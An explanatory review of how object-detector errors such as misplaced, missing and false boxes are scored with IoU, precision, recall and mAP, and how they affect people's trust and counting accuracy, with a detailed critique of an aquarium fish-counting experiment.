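# How errors in automated object detection affect human trust and task performance

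## What errors can an object detector make, and how is trust in it measured?

An object detector is a computer program that finds given kinds of objects in an image and marks where each one is, usually with a rectangle called a bounding box. In a self-driving car the boxes go directly to another program, but in many other settings a person uses them to count fish in a tank, search a suitcase for a weapon or decide which part of a mammogram needs a second look. The detector's errors can then affect that person's work. The detector makes a localization error when it marks a real object with a box that is in the wrong place or is the wrong size. It makes a recall error, or miss, when it leaves a real object unmarked, and a precision error, or false alarm, when it marks something that is not a target.

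Computer scientists measure these errors with exact scores. Psychologists have studied how such errors affect people, often with alarms and other warning systems, but they use different terms for the same events. Researchers have also used "trust" to mean both an attitude and a way of behaving. Comparing the two bodies of work therefore requires matching their terms and checking which kind of trust is meant in each study.

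### Scoring boxes against the truth

*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) explains that a detector outputs a box, a class label such as "fish" and a confidence score for every object it finds. Developers choose a confidence threshold, which the user may not know exists, and discard the boxes that fall below it. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes how a high threshold removes false alarms but also discards some correct boxes, which increases misses.

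Evaluators score a detector's output by comparing it with "ground truth", a set of boxes that human annotators drew around the real objects. These annotations can also contain errors. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) compared the three kinds of detector error in one experiment, but first they had to correct the annotations in a public set of aquarium photographs, because the original annotators had missed some fish and drawn boxes around some reflections.

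The usual measure of how well a detector's box fits the correct one is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (area the two boxes share) / (area the two boxes cover together)

An IoU of 1 is a perfect fit and an IoU of 0 means that the boxes do not touch. Evaluators set a pass mark, typically 0.5 or higher according to Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error*. A box that has the right label and reaches the pass mark is a true positive (TP). A box that matches no object is a false positive (FP), and an object that no box matches is a false negative (FN). Each object can match only one box, so a second box on the same fish is a false positive even if it fits well. Three scores come from these counts:

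precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that have a box. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

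If a detector draws ten boxes on an image of ten fish, eight exactly around fish and two around rocks, it has eight true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If each of the eight good boxes is then shifted sideways by a third of its width, its old and new positions share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, which gives an IoU of 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.5, all eight boxes still count as correct and the scores stay at 0.8. (Some definitions require an IoU above the mark, so the shift would have to be slightly smaller.) With a pass mark of 0.75, all eight fail, which leaves ten false positives and ten false negatives, and precision, recall and F1 drop to zero.

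The image is the same under both pass marks, but a localization error either doesn't affect the score or counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Most people looking at the image would presumably judge it somewhere in between, as eight fish with crooked boxes.

In this example, counting the boxes gives the right number of fish, ten, because the two misses and two false alarms cancel out, but someone using the boxes to net the fish one at a time would try to net two rocks.

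### Average precision and its blind spot

F1 depends on the confidence threshold. To avoid fixing one, developers mostly report mean average precision, or mAP. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, give the recipe. The evaluator collects all the boxes for one kind of object, sorts them from most to least confident and works down the list, recomputing precision and recall at each step. Precision plotted against recall makes a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP) for that kind of object. With p(r) for the precision at recall r, and K kinds of object:

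AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_K) / K

Developers comparing detectors on COCO, a large public image collection, by convention repeat all this at ten pass marks, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and average the results.

For the ten fish, AP also depends on the detector's confidence in each box, which the picture does not show. If the detector is more confident about the eight fish than about the two rocks, AP at a pass mark of 0.5 is 0.8. If it is most confident about the rocks, the same boxes give an AP of 0.64 (after the usual smoothing of the curve). The sideways shift changes neither figure. But developers may instead quote the COCO average, which the shift cuts from 0.8 to 0.08 because the shifted boxes meet only the lowest of COCO's ten pass marks.

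Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, object that AP gives a perfect box and a barely adequate one the same credit once both are above the pass mark, and that detectors with quite different weaknesses can have the same AP. Their alternative adds up the misplacement of each matched box (from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a box right at the pass mark), the number of false positives and the number of false negatives, then divides by the total number of matched boxes, false positives and false negatives. In the example, this error is 4/12, or 0.33, before the shift and 12/12, or 1, after it. A value of 1 is the worst possible, which seems harsh when a user could still find eight of the ten fish.

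Bolya and colleagues sort detection errors into types. With their default settings, a box with the right label and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localization error, and a box whose IoU with every object is below 0.1 is a "background" error, meaning that the detector marked background as an object. A box of the right size that is shifted only sideways changes from the first type to the second when it is off by about four fifths of its width. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) still uses these categories, with the same limits, to estimate how likely each box is to be wrong. It has to count missed objects separately because they have no box to which it could assign a probability.

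### Hits, misses, false alarms and miscues

Much of the psychological work takes its terms from signal detection theory, a mid-twentieth-century account of how a human or machine observer distinguishes a signal from noise. On each trial, a signal is present or absent, and the observer reports one or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Signal detection theory | What happened | Object detection |
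|---|---|---|
| Hit | Target present and marked | True positive |
| Miss | Target present but unmarked | False negative |
| False alarm | Mark on something that is not a target | False positive |
| Correct rejection | No target and no mark | True negative (rarely counted) |

The true negative, in the last row, does not translate to object detection because nobody can count the places in a photograph that the detector rightly left empty. *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) dismisses it as irrelevant to detection for roughly this reason, and *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that evaluators report it less often. Without a count of true negatives, researchers cannot calculate the false-alarm rate as psychologists define it, which is the share of target-free cases that set off an alarm. Computer scientists instead report precision,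 which behaves differently.

Precision is close kin to what alarm researchers term the positive predictive value, the probability that a target is present given an alarm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, point out that it depends on how common targets are as well as on the alarm itself. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of cases that contain a target:

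positive predictive value = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose an alarm catches 90% of targets and goes off in 10% of the cases without one. If half of all cases contain a target, nine in ten alarms are correct, but if only one case in a hundred contains a target, about one in twelve is correct. Experimenters often put a target in half of the images, as Wiczorek and colleagues did. Targets are far rarer in baggage screening and mammography, so people using the same equipment there would find that a much larger share of its alarms are false.

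Studies of baggage and medical images often treat the whole image as the trial, which makes all four outcomes (hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection) meaningful again. But it also makes one kind of error, the miscue, ambiguous. In a miscue, the detector marks the wrong place in an image and leaves the real target elsewhere unmarked. This counts as a hit when whole images are scored, because the detector raised an alarm and a target was present. When boxes are scored, it counts as a false positive plus a false negative. A baggage screener who gets a miscue is correctly alerted to the bag but directed to the wrong part of it. A miscue differs from a localization error, in which the misplaced box does belong to the target and usually still touches it, so it leads the eye there.

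### What the person does with the marks

Task performance means accuracy and speed. In a counting task, researchers can measure accuracy as the gap between the person's count and the true number. De Witte and colleagues recorded this gap and the seconds spent on each image. In a yes-or-no search task, researchers often compute sensitivity, written d′, from the person's own hits and false alarms. In practice, what matters is joint performance, the result that the person and the detector reach together. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that people often make the team less accurate than the automation alone because they overrule it when it is right.

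Researchers cannot tell from performance how a person used the marks, so they also measure behaviour. Compliance is acting as if a target is present when the detector marks one. Reliance is acting as if there is no target when the detector marks nothing. Patton calls the two together "dependence". Researchers distinguish them because of a theory that false alarms should reduce compliance while misses should reduce reliance.

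The crudest measure is the share of marks that a person accepts. Its weakness is that the person might have reported those same targets without any help. Wiczorek and colleagues dealt with this in an experiment in which students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, sometimes with a red or green cue beforehand and sometimes with none. They calculated how readily each person said "threat", using the criterion c from signal detection theory:

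c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve, and a lower c means a greater readiness to report a target. Compliance is c without a cue minus c after a red cue, and reliance is c after a green cue minus c without a cue. As an invented example, suppose that without a cue a woman reports 60% of the targets and raises false alarms on 20% of the other images, so c is 0.29. After a red cue, these rates rise to 90% and 50%, and c falls to −0.64. Her compliance is therefore 0.93. Compliance of zero would mean that the red cue did not change her readiness to report a target.

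Even a good measure of compliance does not show whether people were right to comply. In the ten-box example, one person might delete the two boxes on rocks while another deletes two boxes on fish, and both would have accepted eight of the ten. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed this problem across studies of people who take advice from AI systems. Of 729 search results, they kept only 22 papers that measured whether people relied on the advice when they should. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. (Their "reliance" covers what Patton calls dependence.) One well-known cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated aid's suggestion over contradictory information, even when that information is correct.

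### Asking people how much they trust it

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's standard definition of trust, which is an attitude of expecting that a human or machine agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so most measure trust by asking people to report it.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) counts thirty measures of trust, including sixteen self-reports as well as behavioural and physiological measures (heart rate, eye movements, brain activity). The most common self-report is a scale that researchers made themselves, often a single question such as "How much do you trust this system?". Among published questionnaires, researchers most often cite the checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). The main multi-item questionnaires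 differ considerably in what they cover.

| Questionnaire | Length | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for Trust (Jian, Bisantz and Drury) | 12 items | Reliability, integrity and overall trust, with further items on distrust |
| Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | 25 items | Understandability, competence, reliability, faith, personal attachment |
| Trust in Automation scale | 19 items | Reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, trust itself |
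| Trust in Automated Systems Test | 9 items | How well the person understands the system and how well it performs |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 items | Performance and moral qualities; people may skip items that do not apply |

Other scales have narrower purposes. Some measure a person's general readiness to trust machines before they use a particular one. Lee and Moray used two questions to compare people's trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job themselves. De Witte and colleagues used twelve questions about risk, benevolence, competence and reciprocity, each answered from 1 to 5. It is not obvious what benevolence means for an object detector, and Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that benevolence and integrity carry over poorly from people to machines.

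Two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things. Even the most popular questionnaire, Jian's checklist, can combine two different attitudes in one score. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and had them fill in the checklist. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than the single scale its designers had assumed. A single total can therefore hide the difference between a person who merely lacks trust and one who suspects the system.

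Timing also limits the longer questionnaires. Researchers usually give them after a block of images or at the end of the session, which produces one trust score for the whole experience, so researchers cannot tell which incorrect box reduced trust.

### Trust that fits the detector

High trust is desirable only when the detector is good. Lee and See say that trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to misuse it. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-trust, which they call "distrust", falls short of the system's capabilities and leads people to reject useful help, as some operators did with automated controllers in paper mills.

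Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if people give much the same rating to a detector with a recall of 0.5 and one with a recall of 0.9. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole system. It matters for a detector with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.5, which deserves trust when it marks something but very little when it marks nothing, so no single level of trust is right for both cases.

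Researchers cannot tell from a single questionnaire score whether trust is calibrated, because trust and reliability are measured in different units. A trust score of 70 out of 100, for example, is not equivalent to a recall of 0.7. They can instead vary the detector's reliability and test whether trust changes with it.

### Why people do not always act on the trust they report

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* finds that trust and reliance generally go together, but the strength of the relationship varies widely from study to study. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations reported in earlier studies and found them quite low on average, so people who report more trust do not necessarily depend on the automation more. When experimenters raised the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as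 fast as dependence did.

That ratio does not always hold, and one study found the opposite. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an aid gradually became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Dependence followed the aid's reliability in both groups while stated trust did not change, so a flat trust score did not mean that people had failed to adapt. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have changed how they judged it.

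Lee and See explain that people's trust in automation can differ from their use of it because of workload, confidence in their own ability, lack of time and the effort of using the automation. A radiologist may think well of a detector but ignore it because they trust their own judgement more. A hurried screener may follow the boxes drawn by a detector they think poorly of, because checking every bag from scratch would take too long. Because the same choice can come from opposite attitudes, *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* warns against inferring trust from behaviour alone.

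## What happened when all three kinds of error were compared in one experiment?

De Witte and colleagues tested misplaced, missing and false boxes with the same photographs, counting task and trust survey, so the effects can be compared more directly than across separate studies. People who saw misplaced boxes took longer than people who saw correct ones, but the researchers found no loss of accuracy or trust. Missing and false boxes made people's counts less accurate and cut their trust by more than half.

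### The task and the seven conditions

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. They reported how many aquatic creatures were in each photograph they saw. The photographs came from Roboflow's *Aquarium Dataset*, a free collection of 638 pictures from two American aquariums, with boxes drawn around fish, jellyfish, penguins, sharks, puffins, stingrays and starfish. De Witte and colleagues picked 30 by hand, choosing only clear pictures with several creatures, all of them in the water and large enough to recognise.

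To keep the work short, the researchers split the pictures into three sets of ten. Between 10 and 12 people counted the objects in each set under each condition, which gives about 36 people and up to 360 answers per condition. On pictures without any marks, the average error was 3.64, 3.68 and 3.88 in the three sets, so the sets were about equally hard. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.76. The researchers took this to mean that the pictures were clear enough to use.

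No real detector took part. The researchers started from the correct boxes and changed them to make these conditions:

- Clean: the photograph without marks.
- Perfect box: a correct red box around every creature.
- Shifted box: every box keeps its size but moves in a random direction until its IoU with the correct box is 0.5.
- Perfect dot: a red mark of 9 by 9 pixels at the centre of each correct box, instead of the box.
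- Shifted dot: the same mark, moved as far as a box would have to move to reach an IoU of 0.5.
- False positive: all the correct boxes plus an equal number of extra ones at random places, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1.
- False negative: only half of the correct boxes, so recall is 0.5 and precision is 1.

The shift is smaller than "an IoU of 0.5" may suggest. In the earlier example of the ten fish, it was a sideways move of a third of the box's width. For a box that moves in any direction, by a fraction a of its width and a fraction b of its height, the shared area has to be two thirds of the box:

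(1 − a)(1 − b) = 2/3

A diagonal shift is therefore about 18% of both the width and the height. Neither a nor b can exceed one third. Every shifted box still covers most of its creature's area, and every shifted dot still lies inside the correct box.

The false-positive and false-negative conditions have the same F1 score, because precision and recall simply change places:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

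After counting, participants filled in a survey about the system that had supposedly drawn the marks. The researchers told them that the same system might monitor the animals' growth and well-being or control an automatic feeder, where errors could result in the wrong amount of food.

### The results

In the table, the figure after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual values spread around the mean. The counting error treats overcounts and undercounts alike. The clean pictures have no trust score because participants had no detector to judge.

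| Condition | Mean time per image (seconds) | Mean counting error | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.6 ± 17.4 | 3.7 ± 3.6 | – |
| Perfect box | 17.0 ± 15.8 | 1.5 ± 2.7 | 63.7 ± 17.5 |
| Shifted box | 29.7 ± 7.3 | 1.3 ± 2.0 | 62.5 ± 16.0 |
| Perfect dot | 15.8 ± 11.7 | 0.7 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 10.0 |
| Shifted dot | 18.5 ± 16.8 | 1.5 ± 2.5 | 63.7 ± 16.4 |
| False positive | 21.9 ± 21.8 | 2.5 ± 2.7 | 28.8 ± 12.9 |
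| False negative | 17.9 ± 12.2 | 2.2 ± 2.2 | 23.9 ± 8.7 |

Correct boxes reduced the counting error from 3.7 to 1.5 without significantly changing the time people took. Even with the two faulty detectors, people counted more accurately than on their own. Compared with correct boxes, false and missing boxes both made counts less accurate, but only false boxes slowed people down, by almost five seconds per picture.

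Shifting the boxes added 12.7 seconds per picture, an increase of about three quarters. De Witte and colleagues suggest that people had to count more carefully when the boxes didn't fit. That is plausible, but the times look odd. The shifted-box condition has the longest mean time but by far the smallest spread, at 7.3 seconds, compared with 11.7 to 21.8 in the other conditions. If only some people had slowed down to check the boxes, the spread should have grown. The workers in this condition may have been unusually alike, or their times may have been recorded differently, but De Witte and colleagues do not comment on the pattern. The slowdown is the only harm they found from misplaced boxes, so the result is worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

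### What a person who only counted boxes would get

De Witte and colleagues think that people may have solved the task by counting boxes without paying much attention to where the boxes were. This is easy to check against the results. In a picture with N creatures, someone who counts boxes and never looks at the animals gets these errors:

- With correct or shifted boxes there are N boxes, so the error is 0.
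- With twice as many boxes there are 2N, so the error is N.
- With half the boxes gone there are N/2, so the error is N/2.

The real participants were off by an average of 2.52 creatures when the boxes were doubled and 2.22 when half were missing. How much of the detector's error they corrected depends on the average N, which de Witte and colleagues do not report, so the table below shows the result for three possible values.

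| Average creatures per picture | Box-counter's error, boxes doubled | Share people corrected | Box-counter's error, half removed | Share people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 75% | 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 20 | 87% | 10 | 78% |

The top row's average of five creatures is probably too low. People's counts were off by 3.7 on the clean pictures. If those errors were mostly undercounts, an average of five would mean that people overlooked about three quarters of the creatures in photographs the researchers had chosen for being clear. With ten or more creatures, people corrected most of the detector's errors, so they were not just counting boxes, at least when the number of boxes was visibly wrong.

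People corrected a larger share of the error from false boxes than of the error from missing ones, whatever the value of N. To reject a box on empty water, a person only has to glance at the marked spot, but to find an unmarked fish, they have to search the rest of the picture. However, the false-positive condition also had twice as much error to correct, so the shares don't reliably show which mistake is easier to spot.

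The same average could also come from very different sets of answers. With ten creatures per picture, an average error of 2.5 could mean that everyone overcounted a little, or that a quarter of the workers accepted every box while the rest got the number exactly right. The second pattern would give a standard deviation of about 4.3, well above the reported 2.7, so it doesn't fit. With five creatures per picture, an even split between workers who accepted every box and workers who counted correctly would fit quite well. Signed errors would help to settle this, because overcounts with doubled boxes and undercounts with missing ones would show that people's answers had moved towards the number of boxes, but the published figures are absolute errors.

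People were also off by 1.5 creatures when every box was correct, even though counting the boxes would have given them a perfect score. Some may have miscounted, and some may have overruled correct boxes. Another explanation, from De Witte and colleagues, is that people in a hurry might also have counted the extra rectangles formed where boxes overlap.

The calculation also shows that this task was a mild test of misplacement, because moving a box doesn't change the number of boxes. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI model, Gemini-3.8-Flash: when it gave the correct count, its boxes fitted the symbols poorly 45.6% of the time. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the boxes were in the right place, or that their position mattered to the person who produced the total.

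In other jobs, the goal is to place the boxes accurately. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes on street scenes. The detector's boxes had an average IoU of 86.9% with the correct ones. People who received no hint about which boxes were doubtful raised this only to 88.3%, and they tended to adjust boxes that already fitted well while leaving the most doubtful ones largely untouched. Most of the misplacement remained in the finished work, whereas it would not have affected the answer in the aquarium task.

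### Dots instead of boxes

People who saw a dot at the centre of each creature counted most accurately. Their error was 0.7, about half the error with correct boxes, and they took no longer. This fits the idea that overlapping boxes confuse people, since small dots rarely overlap. It is perhaps the study's most useful result for developers of counting tools, because they can replace boxes with dots without having to improve the detector.

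De Witte and colleagues also conclude that dots make people more resilient to misplacement. Their results are mixed, but the speed results support this, as misplacement added 2.7 seconds per picture with dots and 12.7 with boxes. They suggest that a box's edges make a bad fit obvious, while a dot slightly off centre still sits on or near the animal and attracts less suspicion.

The shift reduced accuracy with dots but not with boxes. The error with dots roughly doubled, from 0.7 to 1.5, which eliminated their advantage, while the error with boxes went from 1.5 to 1.3. The researchers had predicted that dots would remain more accurate after the shift. It isn't clear why they didn't, since a shifted dot always stays inside the correct box. One possibility is that in a crowded picture, a dot near the edge of one fish may seem to belong to its neighbour, while a box at least shows roughly how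 large the intended fish is.

### What the trust survey measured

The 12 survey questions came from the Human-Computer Trust Scale. *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale* (Gulati, Sousa and Lamas, 2019) reports two studies that tested the scale, with 118 and 183 people. Its four parts cover perceived risk, competence (whether the system can do its job), benevolence (whether it acts in the user's interest) and reciprocity (whether it gives something useful back).

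Questions about reciprocity, like those about benevolence, are a poor fit for a program that draws boxes on images. Sousa and Kalju (2022), in *Modeling Trust in COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps Using the Human-Computer Trust Scale*, list the questions as they adapted them for an Estonian phone app. One is whether the app "is interested in understanding my needs and preferences", and another is whether users expect a meaningful response when they share something with it. A person counting fish shares nothing with the detector. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design of a culturally tailored … chatbot intervention*, used only seven of the 12 questions to test a chatbot for breast cancer screening, partly because some of the others made no sense for a static display. A photograph with boxes on it is also a static display.

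The scale's developers have since replaced its reciprocity part with questions about whether laws and other safeguards protect the user. The revised version, in Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), *How Much Trust is Enough?*, has nine questions. Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025), in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, describe the scale as a measure of propensity to trust, meaning a person's inclination to trust a technology. They distinguish this from the attitude that guides someone during use. De Witte and colleagues wanted to measure something closer to that attitude. Still, the scores fell by 35 to 40 points when the detector drew too many or too few boxes, so people's answers clearly depended on what they had just seen.

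De Witte and colleagues report the 1-to-5 answers as a score out of 100 without explaining the conversion. If they stretched the scale evenly, so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 100, then 63.7 corresponds to an average answer of about 3.5, 28.8 to about 2.1 and 23.9 to about 1.9. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues suggest treating averages up to 2.30 as too little trust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate and anything higher as too much. By that guide, people trusted the accurate detector adequately and the two faulty ones too little. But the guide is based on surveys about facial recognition and biometric payment, and its developers warn against comparing scores across studies. It also uses the same ranges however good the system is, so an average of 1.9 may well be appropriate for a detector that misses half the fish.

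De Witte and colleagues noticed that trust was low in the same two conditions in which people counted badly, and they suggest that people judged the detector by how well they thought they had counted. The results for dots are evidence against this, because people who saw correct dots counted most accurately but had a trust score of 57.7, slightly below the 63.7 of people who saw correct boxes. The researchers also did not ask people how well they thought they had counted. A simpler explanation is that boxes on empty water and fish without boxes are easy to see, and people trusted the detector less because of them.

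The story about the automatic feeder may have strengthened this effect, because a wrong total would lead to the wrong amount of food and a shifted box would not. If the researchers had said that the system would guide a net or a camera, the people who saw shifted boxes might have given lower scores.

### How firm the statistics are

To compare two conditions, the researchers used an independent two-sample t-test. In the thesis, de Witte gives the formula, where x̄ is a group's mean, s its standard deviation and n its size:

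t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

A larger t means that chance is a less likely explanation for the difference. The researchers required a p-value below 0.0071, which corresponds to a t of roughly 2.7 with groups of this size. They got that threshold from a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 0.05 by seven, the number of conditions. The correction should divide by the number of tests, and they report about fourteen across error, time and trust.

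A more serious question is what they counted as n. Take the counting errors with correct boxes (1.53 ± 2.7) and with half the boxes missing (2.22 ± 2.2). With 36 people per group, the formula gives a t of 1.2, which is nowhere near significant. With 360 answers per group it gives 3.7, which is. De Witte and colleagues call the difference significant, and they calculated at least the clean-image standard deviation over all the answers, so they probably treated every answer as a separate piece of evidence. (Averaging each person's ten answers first would also have been legitimate and would have given smaller standard deviations, but they don't mention doing so.)

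Ten answers from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a careless worker is careless on most pictures. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. With m answers per person and a correlation ρ between answers from the same person:

effective n = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ were 0.2, a hypothetical but ordinary value, the 360 answers would carry about as much information as 129 independent ones. The effect of false boxes on accuracy (p ≈ 0.003) would still pass the researchers' threshold, but the effect of missing boxes (p ≈ 0.03) would not. An analysis that took into account that everyone counted the same 30 pictures might recover some of the lost certainty. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiment by comparing participants' averages, then checking the result with a model that gave each person a separate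 baseline.

The trust results are much safer. Each participant presumably contributed one trust score, so n really is about 36. The gap in trust between correct boxes and false positives is 34.9 points (95% confidence interval roughly 28 to 42), which is too large for any reasonable correction to remove.

The findings of "no difference" don't show that shifted boxes had no effect. Trust was 1.2 points lower with shifted boxes than with correct ones, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 6.5. For accuracy, the interval depends on how independent each person's ten answers were. If all 360 answers were independent, shifted boxes added at most about 0.15 to the counting error. If each person's ten answers carried no more information than one, shifted boxes could have added up to 0.9, nearly as much as the false boxes did. The evidence does rule out a fall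 in trust as large as the one that false or missing boxes caused. Showing that the shift had no effect would take an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a difference must be for them to ignore it.

### Should developers favour F1 over IoU?

De Witte and colleagues conclude that optimising F1 matters more than optimising IoU when people will look at the detections. This seems broadly right for counting tasks, where a developer who can either find more of the fish or tighten the boxes around those already found should probably find more. As general advice, though, it goes beyond what they tested.

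One difficulty is that F1 depends on the IoU pass mark, as it did for the ten fish. With a pass mark of 0.5, the shifted boxes have an F1 of 1, and people did trust them about as much as perfect ones. With a pass mark of 0.75, the same boxes have an F1 of 0, far below the 0.67 of the two faulty detectors, although people trusted the shifted boxes more than twice as much as those detectors. The advice therefore works only with a lenient pass mark, and the study provides little evidence of how lenient it must be, because every shifted box had the same IoU.

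The errors were not equally severe either, even though IoU, precision and recall were each 0.5. A box that is off by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5, and many evaluators would accept it. A detector with a precision of 0.5 is wrong about half of its boxes, which makes it close to useless for many jobs. Developers choose between much smaller improvements, such as raising recall from 0.90 to 0.92 or the average IoU from 0.7 to 0.8. The experiment tested only one level of each error, so we can't estimate from it how much those improvements would help. Halving an error also may not halve the damage to trust. Freel et al. (2025), who studied false positives from an image classifier with 364 people, note that earlier studies disagree on this. In some, trust fell by a similar amount after any noticeable error, and in others the damage depended on how easily people could detect the error and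 how they interpreted it.

The shifts were also limited to moving the boxes without resizing them, and Strafforello and colleagues had already found that people may prefer one misplaced box to another with the same IoU.

The simulated mistakes were probably easier to correct than real ones. Randomly placed boxes often land on empty water, where they are obviously wrong. A real detector is more likely to box something that looks like a fish, such as the reflections that had fooled the dataset's human annotators. Real misses also tend to be the hard cases. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues rechecked the official labels for 97 street scenes, they had to add 430 missing objects, almost all of them cars that were small, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture. Removing half the boxes from a clear photograph leaves many missing fish that a person can easily find. People might correct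 far fewer errors from a real detector with the same precision or recall. Those errors would then do more harm than the experiment suggests, which would strengthen the case for F1.

The two conditions with an F1 of 0.67 produced similar trust and similar counting errors, which is consistent with F1 being a good guide. But the condition with doubled boxes had twice as many individual mistakes as the one with missing boxes (N against N/2, for N objects), and people took four seconds longer per picture with it. F1 doesn't reflect either difference, and both matter to anyone choosing between recall and precision.

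Both conditions also had the wrong number of boxes, so the experiment cannot show whether trust depended on F1 or just on whether the total looked right. The researchers could have tested this by removing half the correct boxes and putting the same number of false ones elsewhere, which would have lowered F1 to 0.5 while keeping the total correct. Trust close to 64 in that condition would mean that people had been judging the total, and trust below 30 would mean that they had been checking the boxes one by one.

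## When does it matter where a box is drawn?

In the aquarium experiment, shifted boxes slowed people down but had no detectable effect on their counts or their trust. But counting animals in plain view is a mild test of box position. Position should matter more when it is hard to tell which object a box belongs to, or when someone uses the box itself, for example to measure a fish. There is little direct evidence for this. There is better evidence on which badly fitting boxes people like and accept, and their choices don't match IoU.

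### Which badly fitting boxes people prefer

Strafforello and colleagues ran four online surveys, two about the size of boxes and two about their position, using photographs from COCO. The master's thesis behind that work, *What humans consider good object detection* (Rajasekar, 2021), reports between 62 and 77 responses to each survey.

In one survey, participants saw the same photograph twice, once with a box that was too large and once with a box that was too small. They chose the box that better identified the object, or said they had no preference. Both boxes were centred on the correct box and had the same IoU with it. At IoU values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, people preferred the large box, whatever the size of the object. At 0.9, many had no preference, probably because the two boxes look almost the same.

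In another survey, participants saw one box at a time and accepted or rejected it. Their answers conflicted with the usual standard, under which a box is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. A clear majority accepted boxes that were too large for the object even at an IoU of 0.3. When boxes were too small and had an IoU of 0.5, a clear majority accepted them only if the object was large.

The two position surveys used large objects and an IoU of 0.5. Rajasekar's "shifted" boxes had half the area of the correct box and sat to one side within it, so people were choosing which half of the object to mark. They preferred the front or top of asymmetrical objects, such as cats and aeroplanes, but mostly had no preference when the object was symmetrical, such as a laptop. De Witte and colleagues shifted boxes of the correct size, which still covered two thirds of the correct box, so their participants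 saw a milder error.

Strafforello and colleagues suggest that people choose boxes that help to identify the object. A cat's face, for example, identifies it better than its tail does. The wording of the surveys may have encouraged such choices, because Rajasekar asked which box "best identifies" the object and whether a box was "sufficient to identify" it. People might have answered differently if they had needed to know the cat's length.

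The participants came from research groups and the researchers' own circles, although Rajasekar found no significant difference between people who knew about object detection and people who didn't. The small number of photographs is a bigger concern. The survey on which box positions people accept used only five photographs for each combination of object type and side. In it, people accepted "front" boxes significantly more often even on symmetrical objects, where "front" just meant the right-hand side. People have no obvious reason to favor the right half of a laptop, so differences between the photographs may explain this result. The preference for large boxes is better supported, because it held for every object size at three IoU values, across 54 photographs, and participants compared both boxes on the same photograph.

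### Why IoU misses these preferences

When two boxes have the same centre and shape, the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger one. The area they share is then the smaller box, and the area they cover together is the larger box:

IoU = area of the smaller box / area of the larger box

IoU is 0.5 both for a box that contains the correct box and has twice its area, and for a box that lies inside the correct box and has half its area, because swapping the two boxes in the formula doesn't change the result. But the large box contains the whole object plus some background, while the small box cuts off half of the correct area. At an IoU of 0.3, the small box cuts off 70%. People's preference for large boxes suggests that they mind losing part of the object more than including extra background.

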